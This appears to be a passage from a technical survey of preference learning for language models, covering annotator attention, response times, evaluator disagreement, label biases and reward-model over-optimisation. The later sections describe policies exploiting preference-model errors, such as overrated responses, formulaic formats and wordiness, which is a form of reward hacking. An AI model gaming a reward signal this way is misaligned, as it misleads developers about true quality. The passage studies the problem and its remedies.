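A related bound covers the harder problem of choosing among many possible score functions, and it holds even if the developer picks each pair in response to earlier labels. The bound depends on the total information in the labels, and each label contributes roughly in proportion to the square of the annotator's attention. A few careful judgements can therefore provide more information than many quick ones. Liu's team got better results when they gave annotators search engines and a full checking procedure, which is consistent with this, though they did not measure attention.

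### What response times add

Researchers need a task with known true differences to see these effects directly. Xing reanalysed data that Tavares and colleagues published in 2017, from a task in which the experimenters set the angles of tilted bars. In 31,854 choices, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle.

Sensitivity varied sixfold between people. One extra step of difference added 0.45 to the log-odds of a correct choice for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a one-step difference and no bias, the first would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. By Xing's tighter bound, the minimum number of labels is about 24 times as high for the first person as for the second. This variation could come from eyesight, effort or attention, since the model combines all three in one number.

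A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time is weak evidence, so a developer would need to combine many.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows how to use such times in training. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up at a rate $r$, equal to the score difference, plus random noise. The person chooses when the total reaches $+1$ or $-1$. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds of $2r$, and the average decision time is $\tanh(r)/r$. If each choice is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the score difference equals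 the average choice divided by the average time.

Response times are most useful for pairs in which one option is strongly preferred, because choices alone then give little information about how strong the preference is. The last column below follows from the large-sample variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues.

| How often the better response wins | Average decision time, compared with a tie | Untimed labels that one timed label is worth |
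|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 88% | 76% | 1.8 |
| 98% | 48% | 6.8 |
| 99.8% | 33% | 34 |

Dividing by an estimated time would make the scores very sensitive to errors in that estimate. The team therefore designed a loss in which small errors in the estimated times have almost no effect on the scores. On artificial data and an image-preference task, training with this loss consistently gave better estimates than training on choices alone.

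Judging tilted bars is a perceptual task, unlike judging two essays, but there is also some evidence from real preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times helped predict people's choices between earlier and later rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that faster choices often go with larger score differences, even when a model learned those scores from choices alone. With text, however, much of the recorded time is reading time, which depends on the length and difficulty of the responses. A developer has to subtract it before the formula applies.

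Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that evaluators failed to resolve. The experiment with tilted bars doesn't test this, because the difference was visible in every trial. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up at a rate set by the difference the evaluator perceives. If she misses a dangerous dose altogether, that rate is close to zero and her response time looks the same as it would for a tie.

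### What an even split means

Even if evaluators notice everything relevant, their anonymous choices between two options don't show why they disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) use three numbers to describe a pair of responses. A choice of A counts as $+1$, a choice of B as $-1$ and no preference as 0.

- $\mu$ is the average answer across the population.
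- $\tau$ is the lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between people's own average answers.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the interface allowed it.

If people without a preference choose at random when forced, A's share of the labels is $(1+\mu)/2$. The labels determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any values that are not negative and satisfy

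$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

Suppose A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, so $\mu = 0.4$. Perhaps 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which gives $\tau = 0.84$. Or perhaps 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, and half of them pick A when forced to choose. A developer might want to personalise responses in the first case but not in the second, and can't tell which case applies from anonymous labels, however many they collect.

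Asking the same people again reveals $\tau$. The chance that two people disagree, minus the chance that one person disagrees with her own earlier answer, equals $\tau/2$. If labels split 50–50, so that two people disagree half the time, and people change their own answers only 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8 and most of the disagreement is lasting. This assumes that a person's second answer is a fresh judgement. If she repeats her first answer from memory to be consistent, the result will exaggerate the lasting disagreement.

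Offering a "no preference" option reveals $\alpha$. In simulations with at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with this option per comparison, only repeating pairs and offering the option together reliably distinguished random noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the test does not show that real evaluators behave this way. Neither method would reveal an error that everyone overlooks, because evaluators will answer as if the two responses were equally good.

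### Types of evaluator

A developer who finds lasting disagreement may want to know which kinds of people disagree and what each kind prefers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof on this question from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025). The proof shows only that one comparison from each anonymous person is not enough in general to answer it, even with infinitely many people.

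The proof is a single counterexample in which scores are weighted sums of features. Half of all people have weights $w$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-w$. For any pair of responses whose scores differ by $d$ for the first group, the share who prefer the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12.$$

Every pair splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. The labels look the same as if everybody were indifferent to everything.

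Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal whether they are divided or indifferent. Suppose the responses are brief, medium and detailed, and half of all people like detail while the other half dislike it just as strongly. If the responses have feature values of −1, 0 and 1, and the two groups have weights of 3 and −3, about 48% of people choose the brief response, 5% the medium one and 48% the detailed one. If everyone were indifferent, each response would get a third of the choices. People only need to name their favourite, not rank all three.

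Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in a 2012 econometrics paper. If each person chooses once from at least three options, the choices of an unlimited number of people determine the distribution of weights in the population. The features must vary freely in every direction around zero, and which responses a person sees must not depend on her preferences. Extreme weights must also be rare enough that the average of every power of the weights' size is finite and these averages do not grow too fast as the power increases. The theorem covers scores that are weighted sums of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of score as an open question.

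Another solution is to record who gave each label. Pairs are then sufficient, because a developer with enough comparisons from one person can fit that person's weights separately. But the comparisons must differ in at least as many independent ways as there are weights, which could mean thousands of comparisons per person for a language model's features. Grouping people into a few types reduces the number each person must make, because labels from people of the same type can be pooled.

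Chidambaram's team tested this with a method that alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and retraining a separate policy for each type, with the labels weighted by those probabilities. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. The table shows how often the best policy for each type predicted that type's choices.

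| Training data | Type 1 | Type 2, opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types estimated from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types estimated from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was still far below the accuracy with known types. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information in a three-way choice. In a second simulation, based on opinion polls from four countries, each person made 32 pairwise choices. Average accuracy was 73.5% with estimated types, only slightly higher than the 73.0% with one policy for everybody.

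Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal even the population's average score without data on who made each comparison or on richer choices, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Suppose a quarter of people score A 6 points above B, and everyone else scores B 0.69 points above A. A wins half its comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, but its average score is about 1 point higher than B's.

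### Biases that look like quality

Evaluators may share a bias, and the fit can then absorb it completely. Suppose attention is the same for every pair and each response has an appeal $b_i$ that has nothing to do with its quality, so that $b_{ij} = b_i - b_j$. The log-odds are

$$a(s_i - s_j) + b_i - b_j = (a s_i + b_i) - (a s_j + b_j).$$

The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences perfectly, with a score of $a s_i + b_i$ for each response $i$. The log-odds around every cycle sum to zero, so the preferences pass the cycle test.

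For example, suppose a short answer is truly 1 point better than a long one, attention is 0.5, and length adds 0.8 to the long answer's appeal. The log-odds that the short answer wins are $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so it wins 43% of the time. With more labels, the fitted difference gets closer to −0.3, and the model more reliably ranks the long answer above the short one. Low attention makes this reversal more likely because it shrinks the effect of quality but not the effect of appeal.

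Length is the best-known example. Raheja and Pochhi cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues, who found that both human annotators and preference models favour longer responses even after controlling for quality. Policies trained on such preferences then write longer responses. Xing lists fluency, format and confidence as other features that are easy to check and can displace more careful judgement. Earlier examples fit this description, including the workers who favoured answers with broken web links and the preference models that chose a confident but wrong account of US elections. Agreement with the user's opinion would raise a response's score in the same way if it made evaluators more likely to choose that response.

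AI judges can add their own biases. INF-ORM's poor results on the hardest RM-Bench pairs show that a preference model can rely on style, but they don't show whether the labels or the training caused this.

The experiment with tilted bars measured something like appeal. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost the same increase as from a one-step improvement in the bar itself. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

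### Remedies for biased labels

Bias from presentation order is the easiest to remove, because a developer can swap the order without changing the responses. Suppose evaluators favour whichever response comes first by 0.4 in log-odds, and A is 1 point better than B.

| How the developer handles order | A's estimated lead over B |
|---|---|
| Always shows A first | 1.40 |
| Shows each order half the time but ignores it in the fit | 0.96 |
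| Shows each order half the time and fits a term for position | 1.00 |

With AI judges, developers can simply ask for both orders, as Bansal's team did.

A developer can't separate a response from its length, and so can't tell from the labels alone how much of the effect of length on preferences is bias. Adding a length term to the fit and then removing it from the scores would correct for length bias, but it would also remove any real benefit of a fuller answer.

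Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) instead changes how the policy is trained. It follows direct preference optimisation but scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so the score doesn't depend directly on length. Raheja and Pochhi's survey lists a length-adjusted win rate of 31.5% for SimPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 25.1% for ordinary direct preference optimisation, both with Llama-3-8B. SimPO also drops the reference policy and requires a minimum gap between the two responses' scores, so length normalisation may not explain the whole gain. Any preference for longer answers also remains in the labels.

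To measure such a bias, a developer needs pairs whose true difference is known from another source. For example, they can pair an answer with a padded copy that adds words but no content. If evaluators choose the padded copy 60% of the time, padding of that kind adds about 0.41 to the log-odds without improving the answer. Experts with tools and plenty of time can check a sample of the pairs for factual errors. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety, where evaluators are most likely to have missed an important difference.

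## How does the number of comparisons limit what optimising against the model can gain?

A preference model's mistakes do little harm when it scores ordinary responses, but they matter more when a developer uses the scores to search for the best responses, because the search also finds responses that the model overrates. With enough searching, the model's score keeps rising while the true score falls, which is called over-optimisation. Training on more comparisons reduces the problem, but the achievable gain in true score grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

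### Why a search finds overrated responses

The simplest kind of search is best-of-$N$ selection. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes it useless but always earns a very high score from the preference model. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw barely changes held-out accuracy. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring response will pick one of these whenever it appears, and the chance that at least one appears is 1% among ten responses and 63% among 1,000.

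Ordinary random errors do less damage. Suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the preference model adds an independent normal error with variance 1/3. The model then puts 83% of random pairs in the right order. The response it scores highest out of 1,000 gets a score of about 3.7 on average, but its true score averages only 2.8. The average true score still rises with $N$, the number of responses.

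### The divergence budget

A divergence budget, $K$, is a limit on the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting policy, averaged over prompts. For best-of-$N$ selection, the divergence is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is 1.8 nats for $N=16$, 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N=60{,}000$. Once $N$ is large, ten times as many candidates add about 2.3 nats.

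Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$N$ selection to reach the same score, sometimes hundreds of nats. A divergence limit chosen for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter preference model whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

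The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$\underbrace{d(\alpha - \beta d)}_{\text{best-of-}N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{d(\alpha - \beta\log d)}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\beta$ means over-optimisation starts sooner. For best-of-$N$ selection, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

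Normally distributed random errors can't explain the fall in the true score, because the score would keep rising if they were the only errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the preference model's scores are less reliable.

One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten responses, the small preference model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest (0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge), but the tornado's gold score was much lower (−0.34, compared with 0.48). Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring response was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and experiments of this kind count those mistakes as quality.

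More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training for one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. The team gave no formula for the effect of data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with model size.

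Methods that skip the separate preference model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of data by treating optimisation as a selection problem, with these assumptions:

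- There is a large pool of possible responses. Their true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. If $p=1$, every response in the pool could answer every prompt, so labels collected for one prompt are useful for all the others.
- Evaluators compare $M$ pairs. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the true scores nor which prompt will come later.
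- The starting policy ignores the true scores, so its responses score $\mu$ on average.
- The optimised policy can use all $M$ labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$.

Let $\Delta$ be the optimised policy's average true score minus $\mu$. Then

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof consists of two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

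#### The limit from the divergence budget

For any quantity $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $Q$. Let $P$ describe the optimised policy's choices and $Q$ the starting policy's. Let $f$ be the chosen response's true score minus $\mu$, multiplied by a positive number $t$.

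The starting policy ignores the scores, so the score of its choice is a normal draw, and the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Therefore

$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the lowest bound, yields $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

#### The limit from the data

$M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are possible answers to the new prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one that was not compared yields a true score of $\mu$ on average. Let $Z$ be the highest true score among the compared responses that could answer the prompt, minus $\mu$, or zero if this difference is negative or there are no such responses. The gain is therefore at most the average of $Z$.

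The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t$ times the average of $Z$ is at most the logarithm of the left side. Choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The ceiling on this gain depends only on how many responses the comparisons cover, so perfect labels would not raise it.

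#### What more comparisons buy

If the divergence budget is large enough, the number of comparisons sets the ceiling. The table gives it in units of $\sigma$.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if $p=1$ | Ceiling if $p=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17 | 2.62 |
| 30,000 | 4.69 | 3.38 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.00 |

With $p=1$, collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by about 24%. Doubling the ceiling from its value at 3,000 comparisons would take about 650 trillion comparisons. When labels carry over less well between prompts, the ceiling is lower, but extra comparisons raise it by a larger percentage (53% in the last column).

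A developer can get reasonably close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among 774 responses takes just under 300,000 comparisons and ranks them all if the labels are perfect. With $p=1$, picking the best one gains about $3.2\sigma$, against a ceiling of $5.16\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues proved that, for very large datasets and budgets, this kind of design comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling, even with Bradley–Terry noise in the labels.

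### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 Arena prompts. They trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they increased the amount of optimisation and recorded the highest gold score reached. They optimised using both best-of-$N$ selection and tilting, which gives more weight to responses with higher scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

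They then fitted curves of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains, was between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimisation method. The table compares four of these fits with other formulas.

| Preference model | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
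| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because $\log M$ fits about as well for the smallest model and slightly better when that model's labels are noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range but lead to different forecasts. Under $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement already seen between 600 and 300,000, compared with 74% under $\log M$.

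The experiment also differs from the theory. All the test responses were new, whereas in the theory a policy gains nothing by choosing a response that nobody compared. The preference models must have generalised from shared features, which the theory represents only through $p$. Gold scores for individual prompts were also somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed.

A model supplied the labels, so it is unknown whether human comparisons follow the same curve. The team always collected 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the curve may not hold for adding comparisons on the same prompts. The team also did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

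### How far to optimise

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow as $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain and a larger one risks over-optimisation. By this rule, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons grows tenfold. For best-of-$N$ selection, this means $N$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

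The theorem doesn't fully support this rule. Its upper limit on the gain stays level above the recommended budget instead of falling. If the scores were the best possible estimates from the labels, extra optimisation would have no effect. The theory leaves out the errors in real preference models that make extra optimisation harmful. The team measured how high the gold score rose in the experiment, but did not fit a formula for the amount of optimisation at which it peaked.

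Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either, so the rule can't give a budget. A developer still has to find the peak by having people judge responses at several levels of optimisation. The rule is more useful as a warning against increasing optimisation much faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Policy training also shows diminishing returns. When Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed preference model, the average score rose steadily, but results on mathematics and coding tests improved early and then levelled off. Using the same preference model to pick the best of several responses improved results much more than training on its scores did, so inaccurate scores may not be the only obstacle.

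A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it may not improve the result at a given distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train an ensemble of models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are practical methods similar to Zhu's pessimistic estimate.

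With a gold model as judge and 25% of the labels flipped, best-of-$N$ selection showed no over-optimisation up to $N=12{,}500$ when it used the ensemble's lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did over-optimise with the plain average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Using an ensemble added to the benefit of having more comparisons.

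Results with human comparisons are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 preference models for each task and model size, and the models had nearly identical held-out accuracy. Yet two models pretrained with different random seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose models shared a pretraining seed, and both worked better than single models.

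Neither kind removed the problem, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for good summaries became too wordy.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of $J$ models has error variance $v$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

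$$v\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error to $0.6v$, and no number of models can reduce it below $0.5v$. If the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the best of $N$ responses by an average of at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ times the standard deviation of the average error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Compared with a single model, five models therefore lower this bound by 23%, and an unlimited number lowers it by 29%.

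The members' scores can't reveal an error that all the members share, just as labels can't reveal a bias that all evaluators share. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers or new human labels.

### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much it helps to collect comparisons repeatedly. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and retrains the preference model before each, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and the formula must stop holding when the rounds become very short.

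*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed above that level even when the preference model was trained on the newest batch alone, so fresh comparisons helped without a larger training set. Pooling all the batches worked best, as expected from having more data, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

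The results were most reliable when the team restarted the policy from its original weights each round. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better preference model.
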